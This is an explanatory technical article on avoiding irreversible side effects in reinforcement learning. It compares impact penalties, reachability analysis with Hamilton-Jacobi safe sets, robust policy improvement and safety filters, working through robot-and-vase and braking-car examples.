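# Reachability analysis, robust policy improvement and impact penalties as ways to avoid irreversible side effects

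## Background: the side effects problem and two older fields

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. Its designers normally base the reward only on the task, such as delivering a box or cleaning a floor. The reward does not depend on what happens to anything else in the room, so if breaking something saves the agent a little time, the agent gets more reward by breaking it. AI safety researchers call this the problem of negative side effects, and they worry most about damage that nobody can repair afterwards.

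Three lines of work offer tools against side effects. Reachability analysis, a part of control theory, identifies the situations from which a system can still avoid a disaster that its engineers have described. Robust policy improvement, from operations research and reinforcement learning, looks for a better way of acting than the current one when knowledge of the world is incomplete. Impact penalties, the only one of the three developed with side effects in mind, penalize the agent for changing its surroundings. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) connected all three in a single sentence, but they are less closely related than that suggests.

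### A robot, a box and a vase

The usual mathematical model of an agent at work is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, each a description of the world at one moment, and a set of actions. Transition probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ give the chance of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$; they depend on the present state and action only, whatever happened earlier. A reward function $r$ attaches a number to each step. (Some texts let the reward depend on the next state as well, and *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the two forms as interchangeable.) A policy $\pi$ is a rule for choosing an action in each state, possibly at random. Its return is the total reward it collects on average:

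$$\rho(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big]$$

When the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1, later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is one with the highest return. If the state includes a vase but the reward does not depend on it, a whole vase and a broken one count as equally good in the optimisation.

Suppose a robot has to carry a box from a start square to a goal square. The short route takes 2 steps and crosses a square with a vase, which the robot breaks. The long route takes 4 steps and crosses three other squares. The robot gets a reward of 10 for delivery and loses 1 for each step, with a pause counting as a step. Rewards are not discounted ($\gamma = 1$), and none are counted after delivery. The robot's owners also have an old, cautious program that they are happy with. It takes the long route and pauses twice on the way.

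| Policy | Steps | Return | Vase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 2 | 10 − 2 = 8 | broken |
| Long route | 4 | 10 − 4 = 6 | intact |
| Cautious program | 4, plus 2 pauses | 10 − 6 = 4 | intact |

The optimal policy breaks the vase, and it does so for the sake of 2 points.

The robot can be on any of six squares and the vase can be intact or broken, but the robot cannot stand on the vase's square while the vase is intact. There are therefore 11 states, 5 with the vase intact and 6 with it broken. The robot can always step back the way it came, so it can get from any state to any other within the same group. Some policy leads from each intact state to a broken one, but no policy leads from a broken state to an intact one. Here, a change is irreversible when no policy can bring the earlier state back.

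### What counts as a side effect

A side effect is a change to the environment that the task does not require and the reward does not account for, whether or not the change can be reversed. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compares breaking a vase with breaking eggs for an omelette. Both are irreversible, but a cooking robot has to break eggs to make an omelette, while the other robot could have gone around the vase. A delivery robot that leaves a chair in a doorway has also caused a side effect, but anybody can undo it in a few seconds.

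For a single vase the remedy is simple: charge the robot more than 2 points for breaking it. With a charge of 3, the short route earns 5 and the long one still earns 6. Amodei and colleagues consider this remedy and find it too narrow. There are many kinds of "vase", they point out, such as an electrical socket that the robot could short out or a wall that it could damage, and designers may not manage to think of them all. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe the same difficulty by splitting the ideal reward into two parts:

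$$R(s) = R^{\text{task}}(s) + R^{\text{env}}(s)$$

Designers know the first part fairly well, since the task is why they built the agent. The second part has to cover everything that could go wrong outside the task, and this is where they tend to make mistakes. Both papers compare this with the frame problem, an old puzzle in AI research about how to state everything that an action leaves unchanged without writing an endless list.

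There are some reasons to hope that a general rule could replace the list. Knocking over furniture is bad in almost any job, so what a designer learns about side effects on one task might carry over to the next. People have also already arranged their homes and offices more or less as they like them, so a random change is more likely to make things worse than better. This is true only on average, and a rule against change will sometimes forbid an improvement. Still, it suggests a penalty on change itself, which designers could write without knowing in advance what the agent might break.

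### The 2016 proposal

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by researchers at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, sets out five research problems about accidents in machine learning. The first is side effects, for which the paper sketches a penalty on change and revises it twice, each time because the previous version would go wrong.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" begins by penalising the distance $d(s_i, s_0)$ between the present state and the initial one, an idea it calls very naive. Such a penalty grows with every change, whoever caused it. Suppose the office manager picks up the vase to change the water. The room now differs from its initial state, so the robot's score falls, and the robot would have scored higher by getting in the manager's way.

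So they compare the agent's future with the one that would follow from a very passive policy, $\pi_{\text{null}}$, under which the robot stands in place and moves none of its motors. The penalty now depends on the difference between the state that the agent's policy leads to and the state that $\pi_{\text{null}}$ would have led to. The manager moves the vase in both futures, so the penalty excludes that change and counts only the robot's contribution.

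This works as long as passivity is harmless, but Amodei and colleagues give the example of a robot carrying a heavy box, which may do harm if it suddenly stops. In the small example above, a pause loses one point and does no damage, but that is because the example is tame. Five years later, Lindner and colleagues use the example of a car on a highway, where doing nothing probably means a crash. Imagining that the agent was inactive from the beginning doesn't always help, because it may have taken over from a human driver with the car already moving. Lindner and colleagues still listed the design of a safe default for tasks like this, which need continuous control, as an open problem. Krakovna (2018), in *AI Safety*, adds that some agents have no meaningful "do nothing" action.

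To address the heavy box case, Amodei and colleagues suggest a third version, which replaces the null action with "a known safe (e.g. low side effect) but suboptimal ..." and then tries to improve the policy from there. They describe this as "somewhat reminiscent" of reachability analysis or robust policy improvement and cite two works for each, but they give no algorithm, theorem or experiment for it.

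They return to the idea briefly when they suggest leaving the agent uncertain about its reward, with a prior belief that random changes are mostly bad. Such an agent needs a reference point from which to count changes, and they again propose a conservative, reliable policy, with the same four citations. Later, in a section on safe exploration, they describe "trusted policy oversight", which uses a model of the environment to limit the agent to actions from which a trusted policy could recover. For example, an aircraft may dive towards the ground if it can pull out in time. Trusted policy oversight is arguably closer to reachability analysis than the idea in the sentence where they name the field.

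The known policy has two uses in this sentence. It replaces the null action as the source of the state against which change is measured, and it is the initial behaviour that the agent improves. In the example, these uses conflict. The cautious program has a return of 4. Removing its two pauses raises the return to 6 and harms nothing. Switching to the short route raises it to 8 but breaks the vase. If "improve" means "raise the return", the agent has no reason to stop at 6.

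A penalty for departing from what the cautious program would have done could give the agent a reason to leave the vase intact, since the vase survives under that program. Whether it does depends on the size of the penalty and on how the departure is measured. Amodei and colleagues warn that the measure needs care because, depending on the representation, a spinning fan may count as a constant environment or a constantly changing one.

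### The four works behind the comparison

The first work they cite on reachability analysis is *Controllers for reachability specifications for hybrid systems* (Lygeros, Tomlin and Sastry, 1999). A hybrid system mixes continuous motion with discrete switches, as an aircraft does when it changes flight mode. The method ranks the controller's goals by importance. It first finds the least restrictive class of controllers that meets the most important goal, which Lygeros et al. call safety, and then looks within that class for good performance on lesser goals such as efficiency.

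The other control paper focuses more on how to do the computation. Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, start from a target set of states that engineers know to be unsafe, such as two aircraft closer together than the five miles that American regulators require. They then compute every state from which an adversary, or the worst possible disturbance, could force the system into the target set within a given time, however well the pilot responds. The aim is to keep the system outside this region. Around an aircraft, the region stretches many miles ahead and hardly at all behind, because the aircraft always moves forward.

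Like the 2016 idea, both methods put safety before performance. They don't need a trusted policy to start from, but someone must specify what counts as failure. The side effects problem arises largely because designers can't do that for every side effect.

The two works from operations research address a different problem. Planners usually estimate transition probabilities from past data, and small errors in the estimates can make a supposedly optimal policy perform badly. In *Robust dynamic programming*, which had circulated as a technical report since 2002, Iyengar (2005) therefore assigns each state and action a set of possible transition probabilities. The planner values each policy by its expected reward under the worst probabilities in these sets, and picks the policy with the highest value. Nilim and El Ghaoui (2005) developed a closely related method in *Robust Control of Markov Decision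 Processes with Uncertain Transition Matrices*. On a path-planning problem, it gave a much better worst-case expected travel time than the ordinary optimal policy, even when they made only a crude guess at the amount of uncertainty.

This work deals with uncertainty about what will happen, and hardly at all with uncertainty about what is desirable; Iyengar takes the reward as certain. Suppose we change the example so that shards from the vase can jam the robot's wheels, and each attempt to leave that square fails with some unknown probability $p$. The short route then earns $10 - 1 - 1/(1-p)$ on average, which falls below 6 once $p$ exceeds two thirds. If $p$ could be that high, a robust planner sends the robot the long way round. The vase survives only because breaking it could delay the delivery.

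Neither of these two works starts with a policy that somebody already trusts and looks for a better one, as they would need to do to support the 2016 suggestion. Iyengar's procedure improves a policy round by round, but it can start from any policy. A trusted policy is central to *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret* (Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh, 2016), which appeared within weeks of *Concrete Problems*. It builds on the robust methods of 2005 and names the availability of a baseline policy as the main difference. The sentence by Amodei and colleagues best describes this later field, but they cited the earlier work on which it was built.

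### "Baseline" and "safe"

The word *baseline* has different meanings in these literatures. For Petrik and colleagues it is a policy, typically the one that a company or hospital uses today, and a new policy's return must not fall below that policy's return. For Krakovna and colleagues it is the state against which a penalty measures change. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) and other work on impact penalties also use the term "baseline policy", but for a policy that generates this state, often by doing nothing. Less confusing names are *trusted policy*, for the acceptable but suboptimal policy from which improvement starts, and *comparison state*, for the state that the penalty uses. In the example, the trusted policy is the cautious program with its two pauses.

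The two fields also define *safe* differently. Petrik and colleagues call a policy safe if its true return is at least as high as the trusted policy's. By that definition the short route is safe, because its return is 8 and the trusted policy's is 4. In control theory, a system is safe if it stays out of the failure set, the states that its designers have declared it must never enter. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) use both ideas in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* but keep them separate. They use safe policy improvement to guarantee performance relative to a policy they assume is already safe, and they rely on a shield, a component that removes dangerous actions from the agent's choices, for their safety guarantee.

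The term "safe set" has no settled meaning. In control theory it usually refers to the states from which some policy can stay out of the failure set forever, which is the useful sense for irreversible harm. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (2026) uses it for states that satisfy the constraints now, and uses "feasible set" for states from which a given policy will keep satisfying them. A car travelling at full speed one metre from a wall is in the safe set under the paper's definition, because it has not yet hit the wall.

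Amodei and colleagues used "safe" to describe a policy with a "low side effect", which is not what the word means in either of the fields they cite. The short route that breaks the vase earns a higher return than the trusted policy, so it is safe by the standard of robust policy improvement. It is also safe by the standard of reachability analysis, unless someone has included the broken vase in the failure set.

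## Safe sets: which states still leave a way to avoid failure

Reachability analysis works backwards from the states that a system must never enter. A braking car shows why it is not enough to watch for those states as they come up. Suppose a car is driving at 10 m/s towards a wall, cannot steer, and can slow by at most 5 m/s². Stopping from speed $v$ at a constant deceleration $b$ takes a distance of $v^2/(2b)$, which is 10 m here. If the driver brakes fully 11 m from the wall, the car stops with a metre to spare. If the driver waits until 9 m, the car is still undamaged, but even with full braking it hits the wall more than a second later at about 3 m/s.

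The distance at which it is too late to brake depends on the car's speed and on how much braking the engineers can count on. With braking of 5 m/s², the car needs 10 m to stop from 10 m/s and 40 m from 20 m/s. If a wet road can cut the braking to 4 m/s², the car needs 12.5 m to stop from 10 m/s. A driver who brakes at 11 m from that speed may or may not stop in time, depending on the road, so engineers who want a guarantee have to count 11 m as too late.

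### Reachable sets and invariance

The forward reachable set of some starting states contains every state the system can reach from them. The backward reachable set of a goal contains the states from which some way of acting leads to the goal, while the backward reachable set of a failure contains only the states from which every way of acting leads to the failure. A car 100 m from a wall can hit it, but the driver can also brake in time, so that state is not in the backward reachable set of the collision.

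Forward and backward reachability are both useful for checking a fixed policy. Gupta and Hwang (2020), in *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, first compute every state that a learned policy can reach from its permitted starting states. The policy passes if none of these states is forbidden. Otherwise, they compute backwards from the forbidden states to find the starting states from which the policy is still safe. A fixed policy is usually safe from fewer states than the best possible control. For example, a driver who never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s² needs 20 m to stop, so this driver will crash from 15 m away, where one who braked harder would not.

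Control theorists also distinguish a reachable *set*, which concerns where the system is at exactly the end of a period, from a reachable *tube*, which concerns where it is at any time during the period (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017, *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*). Safety analysis needs the tube, because a car can crash partway through the period, not only at the end. Many authors use "backward reachable set" for both.

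The safe set is what remains after removing the lost states. It is controlled invariant, meaning that from every state in it, some action keeps the system in it. Many smaller sets are also controlled invariant. For example, the states in which the car is parked short of the wall form one, because a parked car can stay parked. The union of controlled invariant sets is controlled invariant too, because an action that keeps the system in one of the original sets also keeps it in the union. There is therefore a largest controlled invariant set that contains no failure state, and this is the safe set. Any smaller one would rule out harmless behaviour.

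### The equation for a finite model

Tabbara, Yang and Sibai (2026), in *CrossSafe*, a paper on collision avoidance for two-armed robots, give the calculation in a compact form for systems that move in steps:

$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_{a} V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The function $h(s)$ is a safety margin, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, and it is negative exactly in the failure set. $V(s)$ is the smallest margin the system will ever have from $s$ onwards if the agent always acts to keep that smallest margin as large as possible. The equation takes a minimum because the smallest margin over the whole future is either the present one or the smallest one after the next step, and it takes a maximum because the agent chooses the next step. If $V(s)$ is negative, the system will eventually enter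 the failure set under any policy. The other states form the safe set, and in each of them the maximizing action is safe.

An ordinary return adds up rewards, so a large reward later can make up for a loss now. This measure instead takes the minimum margin, which nothing that happens after a crash can raise.

We can solve the equation on a finite model by starting with $V = h$ and applying the right-hand side to every state repeatedly until $V$ stops changing. After $k$ passes, $V(s)$ is the largest minimum margin that the agent can secure over the next $k$ steps. The starting point matters because the equation has other solutions. For example, if $h$ is never below −1, then $V = -1$ everywhere also satisfies it. Starting from $h$ leads to the largest solution, which is the correct one.

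In the delivery robot example, let the failure set be "vase broken", with $h = +1$ in the 5 intact states and $h = -1$ in the 6 broken ones. The first pass changes no values, because the robot can pause in every intact state and keep the vase intact, and the broken states are already at −1. The safe set is therefore the 5 intact states. A robot that maximises its return within this set takes the long route and earns 6 instead of 8.

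The calculation does more work when the robot can lose control. Call the start square S, the goal G and the three squares of the long route A, B and C, in the order in which the robot crosses them. Suppose that A and B lie on an oily slope. A robot that enters A slides to B on its next step, and from B it slides into the vase, whatever it tries to do. The passes now give these values for the states in which the vase is intact:

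| Robot's square | $h$ | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Pass 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| A | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| G | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |

The negative values spread back from the vase by one step in each pass. Like the car at 9 m, a robot on square A has not failed yet, but it will. The safe set has shrunk to three states, and a robot at S has to stay off the slope.

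If nobody had put the broken vase into the failure set, $h$ and $V$ would be +1 in all 11 states. The calculation works backwards from the listed failures to find every state from which they are unavoidable, but it doesn't add new kinds of failure to the list.

The equation also assumes that each action has only one possible result. When an action could have several, the cautious approach is to replace $V(f(s,a))$ with the smallest $V$ among the states that could follow. This ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million outcome counts as much as a common one.

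### A game against the disturbance

Cars and aircraft move continuously, so Mitchell and colleagues describe such systems by their rate of change rather than by a next state: $\dot{x} = f(x, a, b)$, where $x$ is the state, $a$ is the control and $b$ is a disturbance such as wind, a worn brake or another pilot. They treat the problem as a game in which the disturbance is the controller's opponent.

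In this game the disturbance may respond to what the controller is doing now, but not to what it will do later. Mitchell and colleagues chose this rule, which gives the disturbance a slight advantage, because it can only make the set of lost states too large. Real wind doesn't react to the pilot, but as Bansal and colleagues point out, for any control the pilot picks, one of the possible winds is the worst, and the guarantee has to cover it.

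Let $g(x)$ be the distance from the failure set, counted as negative inside it. Time runs from some $t < 0$ up to 0, so that $|t|$ is the length of the period. $V(x,t)$ is the smallest distance that occurs during the period when both sides play as well as they can. It satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs equation:

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial t} + \min\big\{0,\ H(x, \nabla V)\big\} = 0, \qquad V(x,0) = g(x)$$

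$$H(x,p) = \max_{a}\ \min_{b}\ p \cdot f(x,a,b)$$

The gradient $\nabla V$ describes how the margin changes from one state to its neighbours, so $\nabla V \cdot f$ is the rate at which the margin changes as the system moves. The controller picks $a$ to maximise this rate, and the disturbance then picks $b$ to minimise it. If the resulting rate $H$ is negative, the controller cannot keep the margin from shrinking, and $V$ falls as the period gets longer. Otherwise it can, and a longer period leaves $V$ unchanged. The lost states are those with $V \le 0$.

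The term $\min\{0, \cdot\}$ makes the equation account for failures at any time during the period, not only at the end. Without it, a car that passed through a wall and ended up on the far side would count as safe. To prevent this, Mitchell and colleagues let the disturbance freeze the motion once the system is in the failure set, and they prove that solving this modified game also solves the original one.

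The equation can be checked by hand for the car. Its distance $d$ from the wall changes at the rate $-v$ and its speed at the rate $-ab$, where $a$ between 0 and 1 is how hard the driver brakes and $b$ between 4 and 5 is what the road allows. For periods longer than the car needs to stop, the solution is

$$V = d - \frac{v^2}{8}$$

The gradient of $V$ is 1 in the direction of $d$ and $-v/4$ in the direction of $v$, so the margin changes at a rate of $-v + vab/4$. With the driver's best choice, $a = 1$, and the worst road, $b = 4$, this rate is zero and $V$ stays constant. At 10 m/s, $V$ is −1.5 for a car 11 m from the wall and +0.5 for a car 13 m from it. If the road allows 5 m/s², the car gains margin as it brakes.

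A state with positive $V$ is safe against every disturbance within the stated bounds, including untested combinations, and engineers need not estimate how likely each one is. This robust guarantee does not cover disturbances outside those bounds. On ice that allows only 3 m/s², the car needs almost 17 m, and a driver who relies on the 12.5 m figure will crash. The method can also be too cautious. Mitchell and colleagues note that a disturbance in the game may change abruptly at any moment, so the method treats an unknown but steady wind as one that can reverse whenever this does the most harm.

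They tested the approach on air traffic, using a model of two aircraft in which one is treated as pursuing the other. On about 1,600 examples from the control centre for northern California and Nevada, it detected every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. The proof applies to the exact solution of the equation, but a computer finds only an approximate one. In the two-aircraft model, where they could compare the computed set with the exact one, its boundary was off by less than 3% of a grid cell on average and by about one cell at worst. The error can go in either direction, so careful users keep an extra margin.

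*An Update to the Level Set Theorems in Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Hirsch, McEneaney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the 2005 theorem also requires a convexity condition. If the disturbance can produce two different motions, it must be able to produce every motion in between. In the paper's counterexample, an object drifts towards a single forbidden point while the controller and the disturbance push it sideways. The controller may push with any strength up to 1 in either direction, but the disturbance has to push at full strength, left or right. The controller can avoid the point by waiting until the disturbance has moved the object off centre and then pushing the same way, so that the disturbance can no longer bring it back. The 2005 theorem still counts the starting state as lost. That would be correct if the disturbance could push with any strength, because it could then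 cancel whatever the controller did and keep the object on course for the point. Such mistakes occur only where $V$ is exactly zero, and Hirsch and colleagues see no immediate concern for engineers.

### Systems that switch between modes

In a hybrid system, such as an autopilot that switches between climbing and holding altitude, each mode has its own equations of motion. Lygeros and colleagues extended the search for the largest safe set to such systems. Their method reduces to known results on controlling discrete machines when the system only switches, and to pursuit games like the one above when it only moves continuously. They applied it to a steam boiler and to an aircraft's flight management system.

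*A Game Theoretic Approach to Controller Design for Hybrid Systems* (Tomlin, Lygeros and Sastry, 2000) sets out the procedure more fully. The controller and the disturbance can now each influence the continuous motion and trigger switches. The calculation starts with all states outside the failure set and removes some in each round. It removes a state if the disturbance can steer the system from there to a point where a switch would take it out of the remaining set, before the controller can reach a point where its own switch would keep the system in. When a round removes no states, those that remain form the safe set. The procedure is not guaranteed in general to reach such a round, and each round requires solving a continuous game, which can usually be done only approximately.

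### Reaching a goal without failing on the way

Safety alone is easy to achieve if the system is allowed to do nothing useful. On the oily slope, the robot at S is safe for as long as it stays at S, but it never delivers the box. The question that matters to its owners is from which states it can reach the goal *and* keep the vase intact until it gets there. Control theorists call this a reach-avoid problem. If $l(s)$ is positive at the goal and negative elsewhere, the equation becomes

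$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max\big\{l(s),\ \max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}\Big\}$$

and the calculation starts from $\min\{h, l\}$, so that states now join the good set one pass at a time. On a dry floor, all 5 intact states qualify. With the slope, only C and G do. S is in the safe set but not in the reach-avoid set, so the owners learn before the robot moves that this delivery cannot be made without breaking the vase.

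The continuous version took longer to work out. Earlier methods either handled only linear systems or ran into discontinuities that made the numerical solution unreliable. *Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Reach-Avoid Differential Games* (Margellos and Lygeros, 2009) presents a formulation that covers nonlinear systems with a disturbance and is well suited to computation.

Reachability analysis already had five basic tasks, each with its own theorem: being in a given region at a given time, reaching a region by that time, avoiding a region throughout, and two tasks that combine a goal with a constraint. Hirsch, Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Extending and Unifying the Fundamental Tasks of Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, show that all five are special cases of a single task, in which the system must stay within its constraints until it either reaches a moving target before the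 deadline or is in a given final region at the deadline. The same equation covers every case, and only the condition at the final time changes.

They also explain why one cannot solve two tasks separately and combine the answers. In their example, an object starts at −2 on a line and moves for 4 seconds. The controller can push it right at a speed of up to 1, and the disturbance can push it either way at up to 1. The controller wins if the object either passes through the stretch between −1 and 1 or ends up to the left of 1. The disturbance can prevent the first by always pushing left and the second by always pushing right, so the controller can guarantee neither task alone. But the controller always wins, because an object that ends up to the right of 1 must have crossed the stretch.

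A state can be safe with respect to each of two failures separately but unsafe when both must be avoided. A driver may be able to avoid a cyclist by swerving left and a parked van by swerving right, but may be unable to avoid both when both are in the road. Designers therefore cannot compute a safe set for each kind of damage and keep the states that all the sets share. They have to put every kind of damage into one failure set and solve the problem again whenever they add another.

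### Why exact computation stops at a few dimensions

$V$ can be written as a formula only in simple cases like the car. The standard method stores its value at every point of a grid covering the state space, and the number of points grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 points per variable, three variables need a million values and six need a trillion, or about 4 terabytes of memory. A coarser grid of 30 points per variable reduces the memory for six variables to about 3 gigabytes, but eight variables would still need more than 2 terabytes. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could work comfortably with one to three variables and slowly with four or five. Today, direct calculation stops being practical at roughly six.

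The position and velocity of one object in space can be described with six variables. A model of a robot working among twenty movable objects on a floor needs at least forty variables for the objects' positions alone. Finite models grow in the same way. Adding twenty fragile things, each whole or broken, to the 6 squares of the delivery example gives roughly 6 million states.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* describes a way to split some systems into smaller ones, which may share variables, then solve each one and combine the results. In many cases the combined result is exact. This method made calculations possible for 6- and 10-variable models of a small four-rotor helicopter. Where an exact split is impossible, engineers can treat some of the variables as disturbances, which makes the answer too cautious but still safe.

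Engineers used to compute the lost states of a small problem once, over minutes or hours, and store the result, which became unreliable as soon as the wind or the road surface differed from what they had assumed. Faster hardware now lets them repeat the whole calculation while the robot is moving. *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop* (Weekly and Bayen, 2026) describes a solver that does this on a graphics processor. On a single workstation card, it solves a pursuit problem with three variables 112 times a second, and one with four variables 61 times a second on a coarse grid of 31 points per variable. With 51 points per variable, the four-variable problem takes 0.22 seconds, too slow for most control loops. Computation still grows exponentially with the number of variables, and Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants". For larger systems, they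 recommend splitting the problem or training a neural network to approximate $V$, though the network's quick answers are harder to certify.

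## Safety filters: learning without leaving the safe set

A program that learns by trial and error has to make errors, and a safe set shows which errors it can afford. Engineers can let the program try whatever it likes inside the set, and step in only when its next action would lead outside. A safety filter does this automatically. It checks each action $a$ that the program proposes and, where necessary, replaces it with the choice of a fallback policy, which always picks the action that keeps the safety value $V$ as high as possible:

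$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a & \text{if } V(f(s,a)) \ge 0 \\ \arg\max_{a'} V(f(s,a')) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If a disturbance also acts on the system, the filter uses the lowest value of $V$ that the disturbance could bring about.

The car from the previous section is driving towards a wall at 10 m/s and needs 12.5 m to stop on a wet road. A filter that checks ten times a second does nothing when the car is 14 m from the wall, because at the next check the car will be at 13 m and can still stop. At 13 m the filter applies the brakes, because by the next check the car would be at 12 m, half a metre too close to stop. These checks don't depend on who or what is driving, so the same filter works for a program that is still learning, a finished program or a human driver.

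In 2012 Gillula and Tomlin combined reachability with learning in this way on a quadrotor, a small helicopter with four rotors. But a cautious model of the world leads to a small safe set, which leaves the learner little room. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, credit Akametalu and others with a remedy from 2014, which treats the unknown part of the system's motion as a disturbance and estimates it from data. A framework that Fisac and colleagues first circulated in 2017 also updates the model from data. If measurements show that the road always allows braking of at least 4.5 m/s², for example, the car needs only 11.1 m to stop, and the learner gains 1.4 m of road. The measurements have to be representative, though. If they all come from dry stretches, the filter will brake too late on a wet one.

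### Learning the safety values

Calculating $V$ on a grid stops being practical at about six variables. Reinforcement learning can handle many more because it trains a neural network on sampled experience instead of visiting every state. But the network starts from arbitrary values, not from the safety margin $h$, so it could converge to one of the safety equation's wrong solutions.

In 2019 Fisac and colleagues published a discounted version of the equation that avoids this problem. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, write it as

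$$V(s) = (1-\gamma)\,h(s) + \gamma \min\Big\{h(s),\ \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

Discounting treats the process as if it might end at each step with probability $1-\gamma$, in which case only the present margin would count. If two candidate functions differ by at most some amount, applying the right-hand side to both leaves them differing by at most $\gamma$ times that amount. Repeating this therefore leads to the same solution from any initial function.

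That solution is slightly wrong, however. On a longer version of the oily slope from the previous section, the vase breaks after $k$ steps, whatever the robot does. If $h$ is $+1$ while the vase is intact and $-1$ afterwards, the discounted equation gives $V = 1 - 2\gamma^k$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $V$ is positive when the break is seven or more steps away, so a filter would accept a state from which the vase is certain to break. With $\gamma = 0.995$, this happens from 139 steps. A margin that shrinks gradually as the danger approaches, such as a distance, gives earlier warning than this $h$, which changes only when the vase breaks.

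El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, discount differently. They multiply each future margin by a factor that shrinks with time. The factor is always positive, so a negative margin stays negative however far away it is. They work in continuous time, but for a system that moves in steps the idea amounts to

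$$V(s) = \min\Big\{h(s),\ \gamma \max_a V\big(f(s,a)\big)\Big\}$$

This equation also has a single solution, and the sign of that solution separates doomed states from safe ones exactly. In numerical tests, the results closely matched those of standard reachability software. The table compares the three equations on the slope, with $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Steps until the vase breaks | No discounting | 2019 equation | 2026 equation |
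|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | −0.80 | −0.90 |
| 2 | −1 | −0.62 | −0.81 |
| 7 | −1 | +0.04 | −0.48 |
| 50 | −1 | +0.99 | −0.005 |
| Never | +1 | +1 | 0 |

The last column has the right signs, but a network would have to distinguish −0.005 from 0, and learned values are rarely that accurate. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that discounting leaves such small margins over long horizons. They return to the repeated passes of the finite calculation and train a classifier for each pass. A recorded step counts as a positive example if it involves no violation and ends in a state that the previous classifier accepted. The training targets are therefore 0 or 1 however far ahead the method looks. On 17 simulated robotics and driving tasks, their method had the lowest average safety cost of those they compared. However, if one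 classifier wrongly excludes a state, later ones cannot restore it.

These equations are also ill suited to a world where every action carries some small risk, because there may then be no safe states left. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, therefore estimate the probability $p$ that a policy will ever cause a violation:

$$p(s) = \max\big\{\mathbf{1}[s \text{ is a violation}],\ \mathbb{E}\,[\,p(s')\,]\big\}$$

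Suppose a robot crosses the original slope from square A to square B. It has a 10% chance of sliding into the vase from each square and is otherwise safe. Then $p$ is 0.1 on B and $0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.1 = 0.19$ on A. A worst-case calculation would treat both squares as equally unsafe.

Ganai and colleagues set the agent's objective using $p^*$, the probability of a violation under the safest policy. The agent maximises $(1-p^*)$ times its return minus $p^*$ times its discounted total of violations. Where a safe policy exists, the agent works on its task under the constraint that it causes no violations. Where none exists, it tries to return to safety with as little damage as possible. This suits violations that can end, such as driving too fast. If a broken vase counts as a violation, the agent can't return to safety after breaking one, because the vase stays broken.

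### What a filter costs in performance

Oh and colleagues prove that a good enough safety filter does not reduce an agent's performance in the long run. Engineers have often suspected that filters hamper learning, because they stop the agent from exploring and may override it repeatedly.

Oh and colleagues begin with an ordinary decision process, add a failure set and require the agent to stay out of it with probability one. Much work on safe reinforcement learning instead limits the expected total amount of constraint violation. An agent that crashes once in a thousand runs can meet such a limit, but it fails the requirement that Oh and colleagues set.

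Write $\Omega^*$ for the safe set. An action is safe in a given state if every state that could follow lies in $\Omega^*$. A perfect filter $\phi$ turns each proposed action $a$ into an action $\phi(s,a)$ and satisfies two conditions:

- $\phi(s,a)$ is safe, whatever $a$ was.
- $\phi(s,a) = a$ if $a$ was already safe.

The *filtered decision process* treats this filter as part of the world. Its states are those in $\Omega^*$, and its transition probabilities and rewards are

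$$P_\phi(s' \mid s,a) = P\big(s' \mid s,\phi(s,a)\big), \qquad r_\phi(s,a) = r\big(s,\phi(s,a)\big)$$

The agent proposes an action and observes what happens after the filter has dealt with it. It doesn't need any information about the filter.

The theorem has three parts, all about an agent that starts in the safe set. The first is that no learning algorithm, however bad, can take the agent out of $\Omega^*$. This follows from applying the first condition on the filter at each step.

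The second claim is that learning still converges. With a fixed filter, the transition probabilities and rewards don't change over time, so the filtered process is an ordinary decision process. An algorithm that converges on such processes in general will converge on this one, as long as it still explores enough.

The third claim concerns the return. Over all possible actions $a$, the filter's output $\phi(s,a)$ covers every safe action and no unsafe ones. Choosing the best proposal in the filtered world is therefore equivalent to choosing the best safe action in the original world, so both problems have the same optimal value. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum in the filtered world is also, when run through the filter, within $\varepsilon$ of the best safe policy in the original world.

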